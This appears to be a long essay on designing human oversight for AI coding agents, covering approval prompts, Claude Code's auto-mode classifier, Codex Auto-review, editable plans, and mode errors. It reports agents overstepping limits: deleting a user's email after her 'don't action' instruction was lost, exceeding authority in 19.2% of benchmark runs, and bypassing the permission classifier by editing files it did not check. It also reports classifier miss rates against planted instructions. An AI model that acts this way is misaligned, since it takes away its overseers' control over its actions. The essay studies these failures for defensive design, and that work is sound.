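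Letting users decide which actions need approval doesn't solve the problem either. Yan also had a group of 35 write standing rules for spending money, publishing or sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. This group blocked 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task, or 39.6%, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided everything case by case. Most of the unrequested actions that ran did so because a participant had approved them at a prompt. Designers should provide a default set of rules for which actions need approval and let users adjust it.

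The 60 actions of the database clean-up sort as follows.

| Action | Number | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups or production databases | 0 | Forbid | The harm could be permanent, and the task doesn't need it |
| Look-ups | 50 | Contain | A read-only credential can't change anything |
| Labels on databases in the test account | 5 | Allow with undo | The engineer can remove them |
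| Corrections to a database inventory shared with other teams | 2 | Check automatically | They are reversible but reach other people, and a program can check which entries they change |
| Deletions | 3 | Ask a person | They are permanent, other people may depend on the data, and the request named no database |

Reading data can also do harm. Two of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were reads, one of bank transactions and one of private messages. The agent's credential should therefore let it read the databases' names and access logs, but not their contents.

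Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake while undo is still available. If the cloud provider kept deleted databases for 30 days, that would not make it safe to move all three deletions to "allow with undo". The finance team reads test-billing about every 91 days, and someone last read it 58 days ago, so the team would probably discover the loss 33 days after the deletion, three days too late.

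### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode applies most of these treatments in a commercial product. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), actions pass through three tiers. In the first, read-only tools and actions that match a user's narrow "allow" rules run immediately. In the second, so do edits to files inside the project folder, which programmers can review and reverse through version control. In the third, a classifier evaluates everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

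The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the verdict. It also removes the results of earlier commands and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers may have planted instructions there. Without this context, the classifier may be unable to determine where a command's target came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", for example, it may be unclear whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up.

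Each check has up to two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model then reasons through the case, which clears most false alarms. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

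In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic's configuration guide now states that general requests don't count as consent. A direct request for the exact action can override an ordinary block, but nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a "hard deny". The built-in hard deny covers sending private data to outsiders, and firms can add others. To run such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

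Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions the classifier blocks by default, including deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it in the session and the user didn't name it. A user who asks the agent to delete "the unused test databases" hasn't named any of them, so the classifier should block all three deletions in the example. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes auto mode once the user approves the prompted action.

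Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that exceeded the permitted scope. One cause was that 36.8% of all changes never reached the classifier. When an expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file inside the project folder, where auto mode doesn't check edits. Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks on a newer version.

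| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work at Anthropic (10,000 actions) | | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the employee wanted (52) | 17% | |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (1,000) | 5.7% | |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with testers (1,053) | 11% | |
| Deliberately vague tasks, Ji and colleagues (253 changes) | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier evaluated |
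| The same tasks, Yang and colleagues (76 actions) | 54% | 37% |

These figures are compatible because the tests posed different problems. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong no matter who asks for it, but whether the agent may delete a colleague's old files depends on a rule that the vague requests left out. The 54% is also imprecise because it is based on 24 actions, and repeated checks of the same 24 produced between 10 and 16 misses.

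### Codex and the value of a stated limit

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on containment. It works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it has to request permission to go further. Requests go to the user by default, or to a separate agent if Auto-review is switched on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the 7 refusals, Codex found a safer way 4 times and stopped to ask the user 3 times, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have caused.

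The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it also reads the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex aborts the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first.

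Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well the two products resist planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about which checker is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no checker. Auto-review reduced the success rate against Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%.

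Yang and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer missed 93% of out-of-scope actions on the vague operations tasks, even though it could read the results of earlier commands. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in those results. Stronger models from the same companies didn't solve this. The stronger model appeared to help in Claude Code only because it refused to give verdicts, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

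The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. Miss rates for the same proposed actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also became rarer. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users will often write something less exact.

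The engineer could write, "Delete only databases that nobody has read for twelve months." This would spare test-billing if the checker could see the access log. But the log is the result of an earlier command, and Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive those results. In Yang and colleagues' tests of several models, checkers with a clear rule but no earlier results missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when a command identified a job only by number. With the results, they missed 4%. If the engineer wrote "one month" instead, a checker with full information could correctly approve deleting test-billing under that rule, because someone last read it 58 days ago. The engineer would have to know about quarterly reports to choose the right limit.

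### Does automatic checking free attention or remove it?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that automatic checks let people concentrate on the decisions that matter. They also point to how people respond to too many prompts. Users have often already disabled the safeguard that automatic checks replace. For example, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

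*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who divide their attention this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and verifies each step himself when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has told the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but they kept people in charge of actions with high stakes or wide reach.

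One objection to automatic checks is that they remove people from decisions and hide the checker's mistakes. Yan notes that automated review can be opaque and that the model makes decisions its users never specified. In Claude Code, a wrongly blocked action appears in a list of recent denials, where the user can retry it, but a wrongly approved action looks like any other completed step. Someone has to inspect a sample of approved actions to find the wrong approvals before they do damage.

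Anthropic's data from real use are inconclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%).

Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the flagging rate may differ between modes. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto mode sessions, the two percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. If they flagged equal numbers, auto mode would have fewer than half as many harmful sessions as manual approval. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number flagged in each mode, so the rates of harmful sessions overall are unknown.

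Yan tested more directly whether fewer prompts improve people's decisions. For a third group, of 44 people, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. But both groups spent only about two minutes on their decisions, probably too little for 18 prompts to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day.

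In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and people caught about 5% of the ones it missed. Under the asking rule, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a prompt costs $1, asking a person about everything the classifier allowed pays only when a mistake would cost more than about $175,000. Few routine commands could do nearly that much damage, but some changes to a production system could, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. The threshold is much lower for a deletion like test-billing, because the request was vague and the agent had to guess which databases were unused.

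It is less certain whether people will use the freed attention for such decisions. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. Even if each session sent him only three prompts, he would have to answer nine or twelve about work he had mostly not watched.

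## Presenting the plan so that it can be corrected before work starts

An engineer with several sessions running could settle many of those questions at once by reviewing each agent's plan, the list of steps it proposes to take. All three deletions in the clean-up depend on what the agent counts as "unused". If the engineer corrects that definition in the plan, she corrects all three deletions. An approval prompt for test-billing shows her only one result of the definition.

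A ten-line plan is also quicker to read than a record of 60 actions, and she can correct it with one sentence before the agent does any harm. The steps describe the work in terms of her goal, so she can compare them with what she wanted without interpreting commands. People also seem willing to disagree with plans, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of them. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who use coding agents concentrate their supervision at this stage, partly to expose the agent's assumptions before it acts on them.

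People also approve plans without reading them carefully. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents wrote. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect or undo the result later. One estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

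The engineer would probably approve this plan:

1. Review the databases in the test account.
2. Identify the unused ones.
3. Delete them safely.
4. Update the inventory and report back.

Every step in the plan is sensible, but she can't object to the decisions that matter because they are hidden in the words "unused" and "safely".

### Steps a person can edit

With direct manipulation, each step would be an object on the screen that the engineer should be able to rewrite, drag to another position, delete, or assign to herself. She might take over a step such as "ask the owners whether they still need these" because she knows the people involved. She should see at once how each edit affects the rest of the plan, and an undo button would let her try edits without worrying.

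Researchers call this joint drafting co-planning. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. If a request is unclear, the system first asks a question. It then lists the steps of its plan in plain language, and the user can edit them directly or by typing comments. Work starts only when the user accepts the plan. The designers chose sentences over programs, which are more flexible, because sentences are easier for users to understand.

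In their example of what a user can contribute, a user asks the agent to buy a laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear and the plan is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells that charger can change the step.

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited the agent's plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent ignored their changes. Another said they were lenient about the plans because they didn't yet clearly understand how the system worked. Participants rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

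The study had no comparison group without co-planning and didn't count how many faulty plans people corrected. In a separate test, a language model that had a human-written solution played the user, and benchmark accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But this simulated user also helped during the runs and sometimes supplied the final answer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts more emphasis on dividing the work. It presents a document editor for scientists in which each step of a plan has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the user. The agent pauses when it reaches a user's step. Users can also run the plan one step at a time, correct a step's output (for example, by removing irrelevant papers from a search), and change later steps in response. In interviews before the system was built, researchers said they wanted to keep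 the higher-level reasoning for themselves, and the switch lets them do that.

In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week and liked being able to divide the work explicitly. The chat interface had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of editing a plan from the benefit of seeing one. As with Magentic-UI, the results describe people's experience of planning but don't show whether they caught the agent's errors.

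Direct editing may also matter less than these designs suggest. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review one plan in Waypoint, their own system, and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. In Waypoint, the developers attached 56 comments to parts of the plan but edited its text directly only twice. They mostly wanted to point at what they objected to and have the agent rewrite it. In ordinary plan mode, they had to describe in the chat which part they meant.

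### Plausible plans that are wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge a plan. Its 248 participants, recruited online, oversaw an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite and split the plan's steps, while the others had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, about half could approve or correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, who earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

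Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as well placed if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table gives the share of participants whose trust was well placed. Each column covers two groups, so it shows a range.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Could not edit the plan | Could edit the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades are in one step, but the agent takes one action per step | 11–20% | 13–27% |
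| Credit card payment | No step finds the full card number | 11–21% | 17–20% |
| Television repair | The last step matches no available action | 3–10% | 7–10% |
| Alarms | None | 94–97% | 80–90% |
| Flights | None | 84–87% | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 75–85% |

Every group averaged 50% or 51%. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 50%, because three were sound and three were flawed.

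Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing improved the currency plan a little on average, and 10% to 13% of the currency tasks then had correct results, compared with none when people couldn't edit. But editing made the repair plan and all three sound plans worse on average. Correct results on the alarm task fell from between 89% and 95% to between 75% and 82%. People who took part in planning also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

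The currency plan shows why these flaws are hard to see. Its second main step was "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with buying euros and selling dollars listed beneath it. The wording matches the request exactly, but the agent turns each main step into a single action, so it would buy the euros and never sell the dollars. Users could see the flaw only if they remembered this rule from the tutorial. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still planning. The missing sale would then be much easier to notice.

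Today's models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the failure rates are out of date, but the remaining flawed plans are probably no easier to recognize. The participants also had little at stake. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the risk.

I would put more weight on another difference from the clean-up.

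The flaws in the experiment mostly concerned how the agent works, which users have little reason to know. The engineer has a better chance of noticing the flaw in the clean-up because it concerns how a firm uses its databases, provided the plan contains the relevant facts.

### A plan with something to correct

Plans in Waypoint begin with the expected result and a list of what is out of scope. The agent must also list which sources it inspected and which it couldn't reach. Felder and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A list of unread sources might have prompted someone to check the wiki.

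Each important assumption in a Waypoint plan has a label showing what supports it: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. For an assumption with no support, the agent has to state what would happen if it were false. Reviewers can reject any assumption, and those they don't reject count as accepted. Waypoint doesn't require a click for each one because that could have recreated the habit of clicking yes.

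The same approach gives a better plan for the clean-up. The agent first does the look-ups with its read-only credential and then writes the plan, so it can name the databases before changing anything.

Rule: delete a database if nobody has connected to it for **30 days**. (Editable. The request gave no limit, so the agent chose this one.)

| Database | Last connection | Pattern of use | Result at 30 days | Result at 120 days |
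|---|---|---|---|---|
| test-search | 410 days ago | None in the past year | Delete | Delete |
| test-login | 530 days ago | None in the past year | Delete | Delete |
| test-billing | 58 days ago | Once every three months, from a finance account | Delete | Keep |

Steps:

1. Add missing owner labels to five databases. (Reversible.)
2. Correct two entries in the shared inventory. (Reversible, but other teams will see the change.)
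3. Delete the databases marked "Delete", asking before each one. (Permanent.)

Will not touch: production databases, backups or other accounts.

Not checked: whether reports elsewhere in the firm depend on these databases.

At first the engineer sees only the 30-day results. When she changes the value to 120, test-billing moves to "Keep" and the number of deletions drops from three to two. She doesn't need to know about the quarterly report, because the database's pattern of use is next to its name.

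The date of the last connection wouldn't be enough by itself. With a limit of 60 days, the agent would keep test-billing today but delete it if the same plan ran three days later. A limit of 120 days would cover the three-month gap with about a month to spare, but it wouldn't protect a database that people read once a year.

Some evidence suggests that people use this kind of structure. In the experiment by Felder and colleagues, developers made 83 separate requests or comments in Waypoint, compared with 54 in ordinary plan mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Review and revision took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2. At $120 an hour, the extra time costs up to $20, which is little to pay before a permanent deletion but a lot for a small bug fix.

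It's less clear that the developers judged the plans better. They were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, but their scores on a comprehension quiz showed no statistically significant improvement. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans, and every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 implementations made without a plan. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so the study can't show what share of errors developers would catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, because it found that stating requirements and assumptions helped people find errors in finished work faster but didn't make their verdicts meaningfully more accurate. An agent could also attach a confidence level to each step, but that would help only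 if the levels were well calibrated.

### When the run departs from the plan

Even a good plan only states what the agent intends to do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Several trusted the plan to describe the agent's work accurately, and checked it instead of the much longer code. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. One looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what the agent did in between.

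That trust is often misplaced. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 tasks with a sound plan still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. On the Japan task, for example, the plan correctly called for choosing an itinerary, but the agent chose one that didn't fit the request.

Felder and colleagues checked whether agents carried out changes that developers had requested and the agents had written into the accepted plan. Agents carried out 11 of 18 such changes with ordinary plan modes and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. In one of the ordinary plan mode failures, the developer had asked for a final comparison of the result with every requirement, but the agent never did it. The two sets of requests differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the design alone. But six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode concerned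 tests, final checks or working in stages, and Waypoint requires the agent to attach evidence to each check it marks as complete.

Researchers disagree about the developers' shortcut of reading the plan instead of the run. Dhanorkar and colleagues call such shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* accepts that they are practical but includes this one among the habits that weaken oversight. Both can be right, because the shortcut's safety depends on whether anything checks the run against the plan. If people are going to use this shortcut, the interface should make it reasonable to do so.

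An interface can start by keeping the plan visible during the run and grouping every action under the plan step it belongs to. Magentic-UI groups actions this way and shows progress through the plan. This makes a run easier to follow, but the system itself marks steps as complete, so a full progress bar isn't independent evidence that the work was done.

An ordinary program can check some steps. If the accepted plan allows the agent to delete test-search and test-login, the program can compare each deletion command with those two names and block any that would delete something else. It doesn't have to work out what the engineer meant by "unused", because the accepted plan replaces her vague request with a list. The interface should show actions that fit no step separately, so that she can see them without reading the other 50.

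An agent sometimes has to depart from its plan, for example because a website is down or a product is out of stock. When Magentic-UI finds that its plan no longer works, it returns to the planning stage and asks the user to approve a new one. Of the 12 people who tried it, two said they liked how it adapted its plan after running into errors, and three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change they had just requested.

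A user's own edit can have the same effect. If a user changes a step in Cocoa so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them automatically. This saves work, but the user may already have read and accepted the replaced steps. Waypoint keeps each reviewed version of a plan as a read-only copy, so a reviewer can compare the new version with the one they commented on.

A comparison of the wording may still hide an important change. Suppose the cloud provider refuses to delete test-login while a copy of it exists in another account, and the agent revises its plan to delete the copy first. This adds only one line to the text, but it means another permanent deletion, in an account that the accepted plan had ruled out. The interface should show the engineer that consequence and the reason for the change, and the agent should wait for her answer. It should also wait for her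 answer before changing the 120-day limit she set. It can move adding the owner labels to after correcting the inventory without waiting, as long as it notes the new order in the plan.

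## Showing which mode the agent is in and what it may do

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent only researches and proposes. Accepting a plan also switches the session to a mode where the agent acts, and the engineer's choice of accepting answer determines whether it asks before each edit. Suppose she is thinking about databases when she chooses, and half an hour later she types "tidy up the rest as well". Whether the agent asks before making those edits depends on her earlier choice, which she may no longer remember.

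### Why people lose track of modes

Raskin argued that mode errors happen because people's attention is on their work and not on the system's state. The psychologist Donald Norman, who analysed everyday slips in the early 1980s, traced mode errors to misjudging the situation. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) gives the example of turning the key in a car whose engine is already running.

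When some designers wanted to abolish modes, Sellen and colleagues replied that even the supposedly modeless Macintosh had them, because typing can rename a file when one is selected but usually does little when none is. An agent without modes would have to ask before every action or before none, so designers have to make the current mode hard to miss.

Sellen and colleagues compared two ways of doing that. They built a cut-down version of the text editor vi, in which the same keys move the cursor in one mode and type letters in the other. Twelve experienced vi users and 12 newcomers inserted a nonsense word after every capitalised word in a text. Another computer interrupted them every few seconds with beeps and a number to click. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed, and the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in typing mode. Each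 person worked under all four combinations.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal helped more. It explained 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, compared with 4% to 5% for the colour. People also got back to work faster after an interruption with the pedal, but not measurably faster with the colour. The experts made more mode errors than the newcomers on average, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

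A second experiment, with 15 experts, added a pedal that worked like a Caps Lock key, with one press to enter typing mode and another to leave it. The experts made about as many errors with this pedal as with the keyboard, and the held pedal again did clearly better than either. The advantage therefore came from having to hold the pedal down to stay in the mode, not from using a foot.

Raskin called this kind of mode a quasimode. It lasts only while the user physically maintains it, as with the Shift key. According to *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, a summary of his book, he thought indicators help but come nowhere near solving the problem of modes. The pink screen result partly supports this view, since a signal that filled the whole display was still less effective than the pedal.

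The engineer can't hold down a key for a 40-minute run, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating. A quasimode could still suit a short, dangerous stretch. She might hold a key while the agent carries out the two deletions in the corrected plan, and letting go would prevent any deletion that hadn't started. For longer runs, a designer can use a weaker version, a permission that ends unless the user renews it. Raskin also thought modes that end by themselves after a few actions can cause fewer errors than lasting ones.

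### When the automation changes the mode

The user of a text editor makes every mode change herself. But in 1995, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, pointed out that automation can change mode without a command from its operator. The operator then has to keep track of a mode he didn't set. A typical airliner has about 25 autopilot and thrust modes, according to a Boeing report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), and Boeing found that some pilots misunderstood where certain modes got their target altitudes.

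Crews can fail to notice even a mode they selected themselves. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* describes the controls. Pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or a vertical speed. They used the same knob for both, switched between them with a button, and read both in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a speed of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33".

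The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 800, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. It started down from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. A normal descent would have lost about 600 feet in that time.

The leading explanation, which investigators never proved, is that the crew entered a number they meant as an angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation also considered a fault in the autopilot system, which it thought very unlikely but could not rule out.

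If the leading explanation is right, the pilots made the error while the display correctly showed the active mode. According to the FAA's account, the mode's name appeared near the number and again on the main flight display. But both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway and had skipped the calls crews use to tell each other about mode changes. They were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on the type. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that the Commission thought the design of the controls could have contributed. Later displays show the speed as "-3300", which pilots are unlikely to mistake for an angle.

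That change put the difference into the number itself, where a pilot setting a descent is already looking. Agent interfaces need to do the same. Suppose an agent has a rehearsal mode that only reports what it would do. If the screen reads "Delete 2 databases" in both modes, the engineer has to notice a small label in the corner to tell them apart. She can tell from the sentence itself if it reads "Would delete 2 databases" in rehearsal mode and "Permanently delete 2 databases" when the deletion will be real.

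### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, and some of their design already follows this advice. The terminal's status bar shows the current mode in words, such as "plan mode on". According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can't change the mode by asking the agent in chat, and rules that forbid an action apply in every mode. If the user switches modes while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if that check wouldn't have run in the new mode.

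The documentation also shows several places where mode errors can arise, though not how often they do. One is the Shift+Tab shortcut, which moves to the next mode in a cycle. Two presses lead from manual mode to plan mode, but from auto mode they lead to "accept edits", in which the agent can change and delete files in the project folder without asking. Interactive sessions used to start in manual mode by default, but in current versions Anthropic starts them in auto mode, so an engineer who learned to press twice for plan mode now gets "accept edits" at the start of a session. A menu avoids this problem because choosing "Plan" has the same effect from every mode. Claude Code for the VS Code editor has such a menu.

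Some permissions also change with the mode. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active Claude Code command-line users had rules allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run with Python. Auto mode suspends these rules so that the classifier can check the commands. The rules return when the user switches to another mode.

Suppose the engineer allowed all Python commands months ago and now switches from auto to manual mode to approve each deletion herself. If the agent deletes test-billing with a Python script, the old rule lets the script run without a prompt, and the classifier no longer checks it. For this command, manual mode protects her less than auto mode did. Raskin disliked preferences for a related reason, since he saw them as an obscure way of setting modes. When she switches, the interface should list the rules that take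 effect again and offer to remove them.

A "yes" can also do more than the user intends. When repeated blocks make Claude Code return to manual approval, approving the next action also resumes auto mode. The engineer may mean to allow only one look-up, but her approval also stops the prompts that had just started. Depending on the session, one of the options for accepting a plan can offer auto mode, automatic acceptance of edits, or "bypass permissions", which turns off nearly all checks. Anthropic puts "bypass permissions" in capitals, but that helps only people who read the option before choosing it.

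In other cases the label itself can mislead:

| What the user sees | What she may conclude | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan mode on", in a session where bypass mode is available | The agent can't edit files yet | Claude Code instructs the agent not to edit, but if it tries, the edit runs without a prompt |
| The mode menu on her phone, after she switches the terminal to bypass mode | The menu shows the current mode | The terminal never reports bypass mode, so the menu doesn't change |
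| "Accept edits" in a cloud session | This is the terminal's "accept edits" mode | It corresponds to the terminal's manual mode, except that the agent can edit files without asking |

The plan mode case is the most worrying, because people choose plan mode to prevent edits. A display should describe what the software will block. If nothing blocks edits, the label "Planning (edits not blocked)" would be accurate, though clumsy.

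### Limits that exist only in the conversation

Users also set limits by typing them into the conversation, and these limits can vanish without any change on the screen. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

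The instruction was apparently lost during compaction, when the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. When Yue asked later, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply doesn't establish whether the instruction had been lost, because her question repeated it and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Either way, Yue thought the agent was in a suggestion-only mode, and no such mode existed. The agent could delete throughout, and the only restraint was a one-sentence instruction not to.

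Claude Code has a similar weakness. If a user types "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier rereads the conversation before each action and blocks uploads. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message, which also lifts the limit, and recommends a rule in the settings for anything that needs a guarantee.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents respect limits that nothing else enforces. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 simulated tasks that deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, then ran four models in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents also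 took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had kept within its limits.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, based on a rate of 19.2%. That claim is too strong for ordinary work, because they built every task around a pressure known to make agents overstep. The rate could also be too low for longer work, because runs lasted about five minutes at most and couldn't show whether agents still follow an instruction after several hours. The 19.2% figure is better evidence that written instructions don't reliably limit agents than an estimate of how often they fail in practice.

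Many of the pressures were ordinary. In some tasks, a large amount of input buried an early detail that set the limit, as seems to have happened to Yue. In others, an old instruction still seemed to apply after circumstances had changed, or a standing setting contradicted the latest request. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under these pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

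Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't show that asking prevented the violations, and the simulated user was unusually dependable because it was instructed to refuse every unauthorised proposal. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action. An agent that doesn't recognise a limit won't ask before crossing it, so the software has to trigger the question.

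### What to display, and for how long

Software should therefore enforce the engineer's limits. During the look-ups, the read-only credential still blocks changes if the agent loses an instruction from its memory. Once she accepts the corrected plan, the software can add permission for the two deletions in that plan. Rules that only match the text of commands are weaker, since agents sometimes find another way to do what the rules block.

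Writing standing rules doesn't make people more careful about the actions they still have to approve. In Yan's study, participants who had written their own rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw at approval prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group without such rules. They may have assumed that any action reaching them had already passed a check. When a rule sends a decision to the user, the prompt could state plainly that nothing else has checked the action.

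The display should describe the agent's powers in words, since a name like "auto" means little to someone who hasn't read the manual. For the clean-up it could read:

> The agent can read names and access logs in the test account. It can delete test-search and test-login after you confirm each one. Permission ends when both are gone, or at 15:30.

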